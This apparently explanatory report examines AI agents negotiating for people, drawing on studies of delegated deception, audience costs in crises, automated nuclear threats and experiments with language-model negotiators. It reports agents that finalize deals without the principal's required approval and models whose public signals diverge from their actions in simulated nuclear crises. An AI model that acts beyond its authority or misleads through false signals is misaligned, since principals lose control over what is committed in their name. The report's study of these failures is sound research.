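If people give their agents calmer or more honest instructions than they would follow themselves, an agent that sticks to its standing instructions is already acting on its principal's calmer judgment. The evidence on whether people do this is mixed.

In earlier experiments, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch found that people who programmed an agent to act for them treated others more fairly than people who acted directly. One explanation is that writing instructions in advance makes people think about general principles such as fairness, which they overlook when reacting in the moment.

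Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, tested whether this extends to deception. They asked 741 Americans to imagine negotiating for something important, such as a house or a car. Half imagined programming an agent to negotiate, and the others imagined negotiating in person. Everyone then rated 17 tactics from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this").

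Several of those tactics resemble the buyer's. One is exaggerating how good one's alternatives are if the talks fail, as a buyer does when bluffing about a new supplier. Another is expressing anger to extract concessions.

Contrary to the earlier finding, people endorsed deceptive tactics slightly more when they imagined programming an agent (an average of 4.17) than when they imagined bargaining in person (3.86). The difference is about a quarter of a standard deviation. In a second study with 173 people, the averages were 4.00 and 3.74, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

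Among people who imagined negotiating in person, those with more experience endorsed deception more, but among those programming an agent, novices were nearly as willing to deceive as experts. An agent may therefore make it easier for inexperienced people to bluff.

The "deception" score combines misrepresentation with withholding information and displaying negative emotion. In the first study, people rated misrepresentation 3.69 on average, below the midpoint of the scale, and withholding information 5.09. An agent with no instructions on the subject would probably match most people's wishes better by keeping the buyer's bottom line secret than by inventing a better offer. But the ratings are too high for an agent to assume that anyone who orders a bluff will regret it later, since some people authorize bluffs when they are calm.

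*Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018) first reported a third study, on what happens after a hard negotiation. The 2020 paper also includes it. About 190 people set their own agent's tactics, spent ten minutes dividing 20 items with an agent that supposedly belonged to someone else, and then set the tactics again. The opposing agent was either fair or tough, demanding nearly everything at first, and either polite or rude. When a player complained, "Your offer sucks!", a rude agent would answer, "Well, so does your face!"

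Rudeness had no reliable effect on the instructions, but toughness did. People's average endorsement of misrepresentation rose from 3.63 to 4.09 after they faced a tough agent and went from 3.96 to 3.84 after a fair one. Their endorsement of negative emotion rose from 3.59 to 3.99 after a tough agent and fell from 3.93 to 3.50 after a fair one. The tough agents had never lied, so people weren't simply copying them. The tough agents earned more points than the fair ones, but the players' own scores didn't explain the change.

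The groups happened to start at different levels, which may make the effect look larger than it is. On misrepresentation, people who had faced a tough agent ended only slightly above where the other group had started. On the combined deception score, the fall after a fair agent was significant by itself, but the rise after a tough one was not. The study supports the idea that fair treatment calms people at least as well as it supports the idea that hard bargaining provokes them.

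For the buyer, the timing of an instruction may matter more than whether it goes to an agent. Instructions written when the company installs the agent come before any dispute, but the order to drop the supplier comes after a refusal, which is when these participants became more willing to deceive. An agent weighing the two therefore has some reason to treat the later order as a product of the dispute and to ask about it. However, none of these studies included threats among the tactics or gave people a week to reconsider.

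### Will the buyer listen, and will the agent ask?

Questioning and confirming both assume that people want their agents to consult them and will consider what they hear. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, compared three ways of sharing control. Their 243 participants, in groups of three, traded colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same Gemini model:

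- an adviser recommended a move, which the player could accept or change
- a coach commented on a move the player had already drafted
- a delegate made the move itself, and the player could see its reasons but not veto it

Players could also ignore the help and make their own moves. When asked which they would want next time, 44.0% chose the adviser, 19.3% the delegate and 15.2% the coach, while 21.4% wanted none. One person who liked the adviser mentioned still having "full control".

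The delegate seemed to produce the best results. Groups with access to it achieved about 62% of the largest possible gain, compared with 54% for groups in an earlier experiment who had no AI. That difference was no longer significant after correcting for tests of several kinds of help (p = .10). Groups with the adviser or the coach did about as well as groups without AI. Zhu and colleagues think the players' changes removed some of the model's best offers.

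The coach is the closest match to an agent that questions its principal first, and people usually stuck with their first decision after hearing its advice. They kept their original offer 69.5% of the time and their original answer to someone else's offer 96% of the time. By contrast, players accepted the adviser's proposed offers unchanged 70.6% of the time. If this carries over to the buyer, an agent that asks "Are you sure?" about an order the buyer has already dictated may change little. It might do better to propose something specific, such as "Shall I give them until Monday?"

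This experiment offers only limited evidence about threats made in anger. The players couldn't write messages, so they couldn't make threats, and they had little to be angry about. Some may also have ignored good advice because they didn't know how strong the model was. Zhu and colleagues suggest giving people a "veto window", a short period in which they can stop what a delegate is about to do. For example, the buyer's agent could tell the buyer on Friday morning that it will cancel at five o'clock, but this works only if the buyer sees the message in time.

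An agent also has to consult the person it represents when required, and current models don't always do so. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) built tests from the duties that a human agent owes a principal under American agency law, including loyalty and staying within one's authority. The models negotiated refunds, bills and sales for a simulated person. They could consult that person at any time, but doing so used up a turn. Some deals and documents required the person's approval, and in 30% of the situations the person tightened the terms midway.

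Agents running on 17 openly available models went ahead without a required approval in 2% to 23% of episodes, depending on the model. Of the agreements they reached, 48% breached at least one duty. A simple rule-based agent, written with knowledge of how the tests worked, reached the right outcome without a breach 92% of the time, compared with 6% to 75% for the models. Liu tried better prompts and a check written in code on one model, and neither helped much.

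Liu tested fairly small models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set low, so the strongest commercial models may do considerably better. The approvals tested were for accepting deals and sharing documents, not ending contracts. But even occasional lapses would matter on Friday. Suppose an agent that should confirm every cancellation cancels without asking 23% of the time. In the earlier model, with suppliers still expecting 30% follow-through, the contract ends in 37% of disputes instead of 24%, and the buyer's average payoff falls from 0.56 to −0.21. A company that relies on confirmation would be safer putting the approval step in the ordering system, so that no cancellation goes through until the buyer approves it.

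## How much bluffing and quiet retreat matter in human disputes

An approval step in the ordering system would still let the buyer back down. Whether the step is worth adding depends on how much people gain by bluffing and retreating. If these habits rarely prevent a fight, people lose little when an AI delegate lacks them.

Most of the evidence comes from international crises, because governments leave behind archives and opinion polls. There is no comparable record of ultimatums between businesses, so applying the evidence to them is an inference. Political scientists have mostly studied the question through audience costs, the support leaders lose by backing down. The more support leaders would lose, the less freely they can bluff and the more they already resemble a literal delegate.

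### How a public threat can trap its maker

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modeled a crisis as a contest of endurance between two leaders. At every moment each can attack, back down or escalate, and backing down costs more support the longer the public confrontation has lasted. The argument has five steps:

1. A leader makes a public demand or moves troops, and voters take notice.
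2. Retreat now costs the leader something beyond the disputed issue itself, because voters think the country has lost credibility or honor.
3. A leader who doesn't want to fight will hesitate to run up this cost, so the opponent learns something about one who keeps escalating.
4. Eventually retreat may cost the leader more than war. From then on the leader will fight, even if the dispute was not worth a war at the start.
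5. An opponent who sees this in time gives way. If both leaders reach that point before either notices, they go to war.

Fearon expected that voters would make democratic leaders' threats more believable, and that these leaders would make fewer exploratory threats they might have to drop.

*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz, 2009) reduces the trap to a comparison between backing down and going to war. A leader's threat is a bluff as long as backing down would hurt the leader less than war, but angry voters can make backing down the worse option. The packaging buyer faced a similar comparison when exposure made retreat more damaging.

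### What people say in surveys

Audience costs, the punishment leaders face for backing down, are hard to measure in real crises. Leaders who expect severe punishment will avoid backing down, so the punishment rarely happens. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, note that this has led some researchers to call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science.

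Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used invented crises to measure how much the public disapproves of leaders who make empty threats. In one experiment, 1,127 American adults read about a country that had sent its military to take over a neighbor. Half read that the US president stayed out of the conflict. The rest read that the president threatened to use force but didn't. In both versions the invader won. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49% disapproved of how the president had handled the situation, compared with 33% of the others. The audience cost, which is the difference between the two, was therefore 16 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 22.

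Politicians seem to expect voters to react more strongly to an empty threat than voters do. In 2006 Tomz and three students gave nearly the same scenario to 47 members of the British parliament. Among those who read about an empty threat, 59% thought most voters would disapprove, compared with 15% of those who read about a prime minister who stayed out. In the American survey, just under half of respondents disapproved after an empty threat, though the British sample was tiny and the countries differ.

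The mechanism also works only if opponents know that leaders lose approval at home for backing down. In *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) asked 1,404 Americans to imagine that a foreign leader had threatened a US military base and then done nothing. Respondents expected the leader's approval at home to be 28.6 points lower than if there had been no threat. The expected drop was about the same for a dictatorship (30.0 points) as for a democracy (27.1), which counts against Fearon's idea that democracies have an advantage.

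None of this shows that audience costs are large enough to make a leader fight. In two large survey experiments, Trager and Vavreck (2011, *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*) found that backing down could lose a president so much support that even a war the country would not win was politically preferable. If voters really behave like that, bluffing in public is dangerous for people too.

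But these surveys measure reactions to a very conspicuous retreat. Participants read about the threat and its abandonment within a minute or two, with nothing else competing for their attention. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) doubt that news coverage makes a broken threat so noticeable, and a leader who backs down quietly tries to keep it from drawing attention.

### Suez and Cuba

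Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in crises after 1945, concentrating on those that should have suited the theory best. They found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that left them no choice. Voters cared more about whether a policy was sensible than about whether it matched what the leader had said. They also cared about national honor, but they thought it was at stake whether or not anyone had made a threat. And the authoritarian governments being threatened didn't seem to reason about voters in the way the theory requires.

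Britain and France issued an unusually clear ultimatum during the Suez crisis of 1956. After Egypt nationalized the canal, they secretly arranged for Israel to invade. They then gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to withdraw from the canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused, and Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force. But the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to badly needed dollars, and on November 6 Britain and France accepted a ceasefire.

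In September, 49% of British voters had opposed the idea of the ultimatum and 34% had supported it. In the first days of November, 44% thought the military action was wrong and 37% approved. Yet after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, and his party increased its majority at the next election. His critics mostly attacked him for getting into the conflict and for lying about the deal with Israel, rather than for failing to finish the military action.

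Voters can forgive a leader for dropping an explicit threat they disliked. Suez is weaker evidence about bluffing, because Eden meant his ultimatum and retreated only when a stronger ally forced him to.

President Jimmy Carter lost support after he threatened Iran with military action in April 1980 and failed to free the American hostages there. But 58% of Americans already wanted stronger action in January, and Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his actions did not match his threats.

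The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 comes closer to Fearon's trap. On September 4, President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later explained that they had issued the warning to satisfy critics at home and had not seriously expected the Soviets to send such missiles. The warning was closer to bluster than to a bluff, because Kennedy had not decided how he would respond if they did.

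Soviet missiles were already on their way to Cuba when President Kennedy said the United States would not accept them. On October 16, 1962, he told his advisers that he should have said the United States didn't care. But because he had given the warning, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. He and his brother Robert later agreed that he would have been impeached if he had not acted.

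The vague wording left Kennedy some room to choose his response. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, pointed out that the government had promised only to act, not to invade, and suggested that surveillance and a naval blockade would count as action. Kennedy chose a blockade, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles, partly in return for a secret American concession. Snyder and Borghard doubt that Kennedy's trouble with voters influenced Khrushchev, who had consulted no experts on the United States.

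Their cases are skewed toward the United States, which took part in 54 of the crises they surveyed, more than twice as many as any other democracy. Its military power makes its threats believable without help from voters. The cases also leave out threats that leaders never made because they feared having to withdraw them.

### A good reason, or a vague threat

Leaders who back down can limit their loss of support by explaining why. In survey experiments published in 2012, the political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that the president lost far less support after explaining that new information had made backing down the wiser choice.

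Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, confirmed the effect in an experiment with 2,226 participants. People punished a president who dropped a threat but rewarded one who cited new information for doing so. The same explanation helped less if the president had promised to stay out of a war and then joined it. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, found that Americans punished both Barack Obama and Donald Trump for empty threats, and that saying a retreat was in America's interest also reduced the punishment.

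In the 1980s, for example, the Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua when it learned that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter jets there after all. The packaging buyer could similarly tell their boss that the supplier had offered free delivery. Such a retreat saves face even though it is not quiet, but it requires someone who can recognize a good reason to stop.

A vague threat makes retreat easier still, but it can also trap the person who made it. In 2000 the political scientist Scott Sagan warned of a "commitment trap" in American policy on chemical and biological weapons. Presidents had hinted at nuclear retaliation without promising it, as George H. W. Bush did to Saddam Hussein. Sagan argued that if an enemy used such weapons anyway, a president might feel compelled to launch a nuclear strike to protect the country's reputation.

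Researchers later tested part of this argument on 1,001 Americans. Participants read a scenario in which North Korea was preparing a chemical attack. In one version the president made no threat, in another he promised an "overwhelming and devastating" response with all military options available, and in a third he threatened to use nuclear weapons. North Korea then killed 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops, and the president retaliated with either nuclear or conventional weapons.

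When a leader used conventional weapons, he lost no measurable support if he had made a vague threat rather than none, but lost a significant amount if he had explicitly threatened a nuclear strike. After a vague threat, people disapproved more of a nuclear strike than of a conventional one. A follow-up experiment found that people thought nuclear retaliation was about as likely after the vague threat as after the explicit one. The vague threat therefore seemed to keep most of the explicit threat's credibility while leaving the leader room to back down.

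The president in this experiment still used force, so backing down was easier for him than for a president who does nothing. The experiment also does not rule out Sagan's trap, because a president might wrongly believe that voters would punish him, and allies and enemies may judge him differently than voters do.

### How often do people follow through?

In the earlier model, humans were assumed to carry out 30% of the threats that meet resistance. The historical record offers no simple replacement for that number. According to Snyder and Borghard, Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing studied twentieth-century crises and found that pure bluffs were extremely rare. Leaders who issued clear ultimatums had almost always decided to fight, and some wanted an excuse to attack. Far more often, leaders warned of "grave consequences" without saying what these would be.

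The rate of bluffing and retreat is hard to measure. Snyder and Borghard cite a review by Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser showing that the usual databases contain many crises in which nobody made a relevant threat. Researchers must also decide what counts as following through. Carter sent a mission to rescue the hostages in Iran a week after threatening military action, but he called the mission humanitarian. The same question arises when a government threatens a full embargo and imposes a partial one.

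Even a perfect count of the threats that met resistance would not show how many threats people mean. Suppose leaders make 100 threats and mean 30. Their targets can partly tell which ones are real, so they yield to 18 of the 30 sincere threats and 7 of the 70 bluffs. The other 75 threats meet resistance, and the leaders carry out the 12 that were sincere. Their follow-through rate is 16%, although they meant 30% of their threats.

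Quiet retreats distort the figure in the other direction. If half of the 63 bluffs lapse unrecorded, the recorded rate rises to 28%. Leaders who fear punishment also bluff less, which raises the rate further. A high recorded rate could therefore mean that people rarely bluff or that they hide their bluffs well.

### The tariff deadlines of 2025

Trump's tariff deadlines show how hard it can be to classify even a very public threat. On April 2, 2025, he announced new tariffs on most of America's trading partners, and American shares fell by about 12% in four trading days. The higher rates took effect on April 9. About half a day later he suspended most of them for 90 days, but kept a 10% tariff and raised the rate on China. He said more than 75 countries had asked to negotiate, the kind of new information that helped presidents in the surveys.

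In May Trump threatened the European Union with a 50% tariff starting June 1, then two days later moved the date to July 9. In July he postponed the general deadline to August 1. New rates on dozens of countries, many different from the ones he announced in April, took effect on August 7. A researcher could reasonably count the April threat as carried out, abandoned or delayed.

Trump lost some credibility by retreating. By May, people on Wall Street were using the acronym TACO, for "Trump always chickens out", and when a reporter asked him about it, he said he was negotiating. Share prices also reacted much less to his threats in July than in April, though investors had other reasons to be more confident by then. But he did impose tariffs in August, so anyone who had taken the postponements as proof of a bluff was wrong. His threats also still worked on some targets. The European Union accepted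 a 15% tariff on most of its exports in late July, after Trump had threatened 30%.

Voters may have cared less about the inconsistency than investors did. Chaudoin (2012) found that learning their leader had broken a trade agreement bothered people with no opinion on free trade but had little effect on people who already had one. Voters who disliked the tariffs had reason to welcome each delay, as British voters welcomed the ceasefire at Suez.

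### When bluffing causes the fight

Bluffing can also start wars. A target that has heard many empty threats may dismiss a real one, as Germany dismissed Russia's warning in July 1914. A threatener may also be too sure that the other side will give way. After 1959, India moved troops forward along its disputed border with China. Its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, thought China was unlikely to fight, but China attacked in October 1962 and drove the Indian troops back. Nehru was relying on a threat he didn't expect to have to carry out, though he wasn't bluffing in the strict sense.

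A reputation for backing down need not ruin later threats. In October 1993, days after American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu, an American ship bringing troops to Haiti turned back when a hostile crowd gathered on the dock in Port-au-Prince. The following year, President Bill Clinton threatened to invade, and Haiti's military leaders still gave in when faced with an invasion force that was ready to land.

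Much of the disagreement goes away if one considers bluffing and retreat separately, because in the earlier model bluffing causes fights and retreat prevents them. Breaks fell from 24% of disputes to 10% when targets knew that the threatener no longer bluffed, but rose to 80% when the threatener secretly lost the ability to retreat.

The historical evidence fits this fairly well. Leaders seldom bluffed outright, but they used vague threats to learn how much the other side would risk while keeping a way out. Snyder and Borghard think unnecessary wars would be far more frequent if leaders committed themselves before learning this. Their claim can't be tested directly, because we can't observe how the Cuban missile crisis, for example, would have gone if Kennedy had promised to invade.

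A company has less to fear from a broken contract than a government has from a war, so it has less reason to preserve every way of backing down. The buyer also answers to a boss rather than to voters, and the boss may never hear about the ultimatum. Still, if business disputes resemble these crises, an AI agent that refuses to bluff would remove little that prevents conflict, but one that cancels automatically on Friday would remove the chance to back down quietly, which does help prevent it.

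## How people respond to threats and offers from machines

When a company lets an agent cancel automatically, it gives up its chance to back down in the hope of making its threat more effective. That assumes people believe a machine's threat more readily than a person's.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested the assumption by surveying the British public and British members of parliament (MPs) about a nuclear threat. Automation made some people more willing to give way, but not always because they found the threat more believable.

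### A nuclear threat from Putin or from a computer

Participants read about a crisis in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian troops have invaded Estonia, which Britain has promised to defend as a fellow NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

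The story then continued in one of two ways. In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision, and British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that he had given the order to his military. In the automated version, Putin also announced that the response would be "completely automated". Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft, and a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The agencies confirmed this order too and said the system was switched on.

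Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, a measure of how credible they found the threat. They also estimated the chance of a launch by mistake if NATO did not cross it, and said whether they would support Britain crossing it alongside its allies.

Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times:

- In September 2023, 800 UK citizens each read one of the two explicit threats.
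- In February 2024, about 1,060 citizens did the same, but without the sentences about who would make the final decision. A real system might include an override, so this was a harder test.
- In October 2024, 117 MPs read both threats in random order, in the February wording.

The table shows how people's answers to the automated threat differed from their answers to the non-automated one.

| | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 MPs |
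|---|---|---|---|
| **Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line** | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference (about 39% for both) |
| **Willingness to cross the line** | Lower (20% strongly opposed, against 10.9%) | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| **Perceived chance of a launch by mistake** | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

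The public took the automated threat more seriously but was far from certain that it would be carried out. If facing a literal delegate raised suppliers' expectations of follow-through by the same 12 points, they would yield in 28% of disputes in the earlier model instead of 20%, and the delegate would carry out its threat in the other 72%. Support for crossing Putin's line also stayed between 42% and 47% in the first survey, and Schwartz and Horowitz think some of these supporters assumed that Russia was bluffing.

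The effect on yielding was no longer statistically significant when the story did not rule out an override. That could be chance, or people may fear an automated threat mainly when they believe nobody can stop it.

The figures on accidents complicate the usual explanation of why automated threats work. Someone who complies with a threat gives something up to be safer. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived risk of a launch by about as much when NATO complied as when it didn't, so complying reduced that risk no more with the computer in charge than with Putin. The MPs' answers were similar: on average, they thought complying would lower the risk from 38.5% to 26.3% with Putin in charge, and from 39.1% to 28.2% with the computer. Yet both groups were less willing to cross the computer's line than Putin's. They may have been reacting to the overall danger rather than to how much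 their own choice would change it.

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of accidents might itself push a target to back down. A supplier who thought it through might instead hold firm, because mistaken cancellations made yielding less attractive in the earlier model.

### Why the MPs gave way

The MPs were less willing to defy the computer than to defy Putin, even though they thought a nuclear attack equally likely in both cases. The effect was small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale.

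Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. First, an MP might put the risk at 39% in both cases but be less sure of that figure for a new technology, especially as nobody can reason with a computer during a crisis. When nuclear war is a possible outcome, that uncertainty may be enough to make an MP choose the safer course. Second, MPs may have expected an easier time justifying a retreat to voters if they could point to an unprecedented machine.

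Schwartz and Horowitz tested neither explanation. YouGov, the polling company that surveyed the MPs, limited the number of questions, and the researchers used theirs on credibility, yielding and accidents. They could have tested the first explanation by asking the MPs how confident they were in their estimates. Testing the second would have required a version of the story in which voters never learned about the computer. With only 117 MPs, the result could also be partly due to chance.

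The public's answers also suggest that credibility explains only part of automation's effect on yielding. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, estimated that credibility explained a little over a quarter of that effect in the first survey. The estimate is only suggestive because it rests on correlations.

The earlier version also compares explicit threats with a vague one, which every participant read first. In the vague threat, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft and mentioned that Russia could detect them, but didn't say what he would do. After reading it, 35% of the first sample thought a nuclear attack more likely than not if NATO went ahead, compared with 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. Among MPs, making the threat explicit raised opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on the seven-point scale, about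 twice the further 0.18 that automating it added.

This seems to conflict with the survey about North Korea, in which a vague threat was about as believable as an explicit one. But that vague threat still mentioned a devastating response, while Putin's warning mentioned no consequence. For the packaging buyer, "We will have to look at our options" is closer to Putin's warning.

The crisis was imaginary, and participants risked nothing by defying Putin. Intelligence agencies also told them that the machine was on. A real target would worry about this most, and a packaging supplier would have only the buyer's word for it. Schwartz and Horowitz studied only the target's side. They didn't ask whether Putin might later want to drop his threat, or whether participants thought he would. The results are therefore evidence about what a threatener gains from automation, but not about the harm of losing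 a quiet way to back down.

### Dead Hand as a real automated threat

The closest real example is Perimeter, the secret Soviet system described earlier, which people in the West call Dead Hand. If an attack cut normal communications, a missile carrying a radio transmitter instead of a warhead would fly over the country and broadcast the launch order to the other missiles. According to RBC's *Что такое система «Мертвая рука» («Периметр») и как она работает*, the Soviet military tested the system in 1984. A command missile launched near Polotsk, in what is now Belarus, passed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then hit a test range in Kamchatka. The system went on duty in January 1985.

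ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that Soviet officials kept the system secret partly because they feared the United States would try to disable it. Proving to the other side that a threat is automatic also shows them what to attack. Soviet officials also considered and rejected a version that would have launched missiles with no human involved.

Russian officials have since become more open. Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* reports that in 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on combat duty. In the summer of 2025, Donald Trump told Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, to watch his words. Medvedev answered that Trump should remember how dangerous the "legendary 'Dead Hand'" could be, according to Avaz's *Medvedev podsjetio Trampa na ruski sistem "Mrtva ruka"*.

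Medvedev's remark was closer to bluster than to a threat, as this report defines those terms. He made no demand and was relying on the system's reputation. The system exists to retaliate after a nuclear attack has destroyed Russia's leadership, so a quarrel about words could not have set it off.

It is also unclear how automatic the system is now. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) cites a developer of the system who says that, after modernization, it can act without a final human decision once someone has activated it in the right mode. The details are classified, and Russia might benefit if other governments believed this, whether or not it is true. Participants in the British surveys never had to judge such a claim.

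### A war game at machine speed

A person who faces an automated threat may have machines of their own. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a war game designed to explore what happens in that case. The game predates today's language models.

One wargame was set in a future where China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and every side had AI and autonomous weapons. Policy researcher Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, explained in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team wanted to know whether decisions made at machine speed could make a crisis escalate at machine speed. In the game they did, and the machines escalated in ways that the players neither expected nor managed to control.

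The team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. But the fighting went on to kill people, and Wong recalled that it was "a different game after that". Before those deaths, a player could perhaps have treated the damage as lost equipment and let the matter go.

Players also put their weapons on different autonomy settings to show how determined they were, much as a company might tell a supplier that its agent no longer needs anyone's approval. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks, 2023) describes the same signal, in which a country openly switches a weapon to autonomous mode and so takes the decision to fire out of human hands. But a player who can turn the setting up can usually turn it down again, which weakens the signal.

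Autonomy also creates a new way to bluff. Sacks imagines a country that blockades an area with autonomous weapons and announces that they will attack anything that comes too close. If the attacker believes this but the weapons are untested or have performed inconsistently in tests, he calls it a "Tripwire Bluff". The country is misleading the other side about what a machine will do, rather than what a person intends to do. Even the bluffer may not know what will happen if the attacker advances anyway. The weapons might fail to fire, or they might work perfectly and start the war.

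RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially attempts to calm things down. A quiet retreat is one such attempt. A person might understand why a rival's ships have slowed down, but a system built to exploit openings quickly might treat the pause as an opportunity. One game can show that this failure is possible, but not how common it would be. RAND's conclusion was also a forecast about future machines.

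### Refusing a machine's offer

A supplier who receives an ultimatum from an agent must choose between a poor deal and a refusal that may cost even more. An experiment at the University of Osaka in March 2026 put people in a similar position, with small but real sums at stake. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 students play ten rounds of a game in which two players divide 100 points. Each round had up to three stages:

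1. The first player offers the second a share. If the second accepts, the round ends.
2. If the second player refuses, they make a counteroffer. By now each point is worth only 60% of its original value to the first player and 40% to the second.
3. If the first player refuses that, they make a final offer, with points worth 36% and 16%. If the second player refuses again, both get nothing.

Working backwards shows what two players who cared only about money would do. In the last stage, the first player could keep all 100 points, which by then would be worth 36 to them. To avoid reaching that stage, the second player would have to offer 60 points in the second stage, also worth 36 to the first player, and keep 40, worth 16 to the second. The first player therefore needs to offer only 16 points at the start, and the second should accept.

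Fu and colleagues divided the students into three groups of 26. Students in the first group played against each other. Those in the second played against GPT-5.4, an OpenAI language model, and the model's points went to nobody. Those in the third also played against GPT-5.4, but under a rule that could turn the model's earnings into another participant's pay.

People were a little less generous to the model than to each other. Their average opening offer was 41.7 points to a person, 38.2 to the model, and 38.3 to the model when its earnings could go to someone else. Of the 130 opening offers in each group, 27 were even splits when people faced a person, compared with 9 and 11 in the two groups that faced the model. Only one opening offer was exactly 16.

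However, students gave in to the model about as often as they did to people, accepting 86.0% of its offers below 50 points and 85.3% of such offers from people. The model nearly always offered 40 points, and nobody can gain by refusing that amount, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 to the second player in the next stage. Students who refused gave up points to punish a program that had nothing at stake. Based on the counteroffers that followed, Fu and colleagues found that students gave up points in all 18 refusals of the model's opening offers, compared with 11 of the 15 refusals between people.

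Some of these students turned down a machine's offer at their own expense, apparently out of resentment, about as often as they turned down a person's. This matters for any company that expects suppliers to treat a machine's ultimatum as fixed and plan around it.

Players settled on the first offer in 88% of rounds between people, and in 85% and 91% of rounds with the model. Of the 15 rounds in which two people did not settle at once, 11 ended with nothing for either player. When the model's points went to nobody, this happened in only 5 of 38 such rounds. One likely reason is that the model became generous after refusing an offer, proposing to give the student 58 points on average. The samples are too small to establish much, but they are some evidence that a stalled negotiation can recover if one side makes giving way easy.

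Students accepted 97.6% of the model's offers below 50 points when its earnings were linked to another person's pay, up from 86.0% without the link. Fu and colleagues think students were reluctant to hurt someone else by refusing. But the instructions said only that a student's own payment might depend on the AI's earnings, so some students may have accepted to protect their own pay. Each group also had only 26 people, who each made several decisions, so the percentages are less precise than they look.

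Other experiments that Fu and colleagues review had mixed results. Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people refused unfavorable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. Shen and Jin (2024) found that people adjusted their counteroffers less when haggling with an algorithm, because they thought its offers were better informed. In the study closest to the packaging dispute, Chen and Huang (2026) had people play retailers who negotiated with AI suppliers over price and quantity. The results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people. But the AI suppliers got higher prices when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

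None of these experiments included a threat to end a relationship. In the packaging dispute, the agent's gains would go to the manufacturer, so the last Osaka group is the closest match. But a supplier may care less about a customer's profits than a student cares about another student's pay, and so may be more willing to refuse.

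## Do AI negotiators bluff, and do they back down?

If the supplier refuses, the buyer's agent must either carry out the threat or drop it. Researchers have studied similar choices by language models in simulated nuclear crises and in haggling over prices. The models misled their opponents in both settings. They never made a concession in the best-known crisis simulation, but in the most recent price experiment they conceded enough to reach a deal almost every time.

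### A nuclear crisis between models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play in pairs as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a signal and an action. The signal publicly declared what the model would do, but the action didn't have to match it. Both came from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to nuclear attacks on cities. Payne scored each option to measure the gap between signals and actions, but the models saw only descriptions of the options. Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions scored 0, all-out conventional war 100, a limited nuclear strike 450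 and full nuclear war 1,000.

Payne counted a signal and an action as matching if they were within 50 points of each other. They matched roughly 70% of the time overall.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action matched the signal** | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| **Action went further than the signal** | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| **Action fell short of the signal** | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |

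The closest thing here to a bluff is an action that fell short of its signal. The 50-point margin misses smaller shortfalls. For example, a leader who announced all-out conventional war (100) but only exchanged artillery fire across the border (60) would count as having matched their signal.

These bluffs also had little chance of working. Both models chose their moves at the same time, and each saw the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the action it accompanied. So a model had to act before its signal could frighten its opponent into yielding, and a false signal could only affect its reputation. By contrast, an ultimatum that expires on Friday gives the supplier days to yield.

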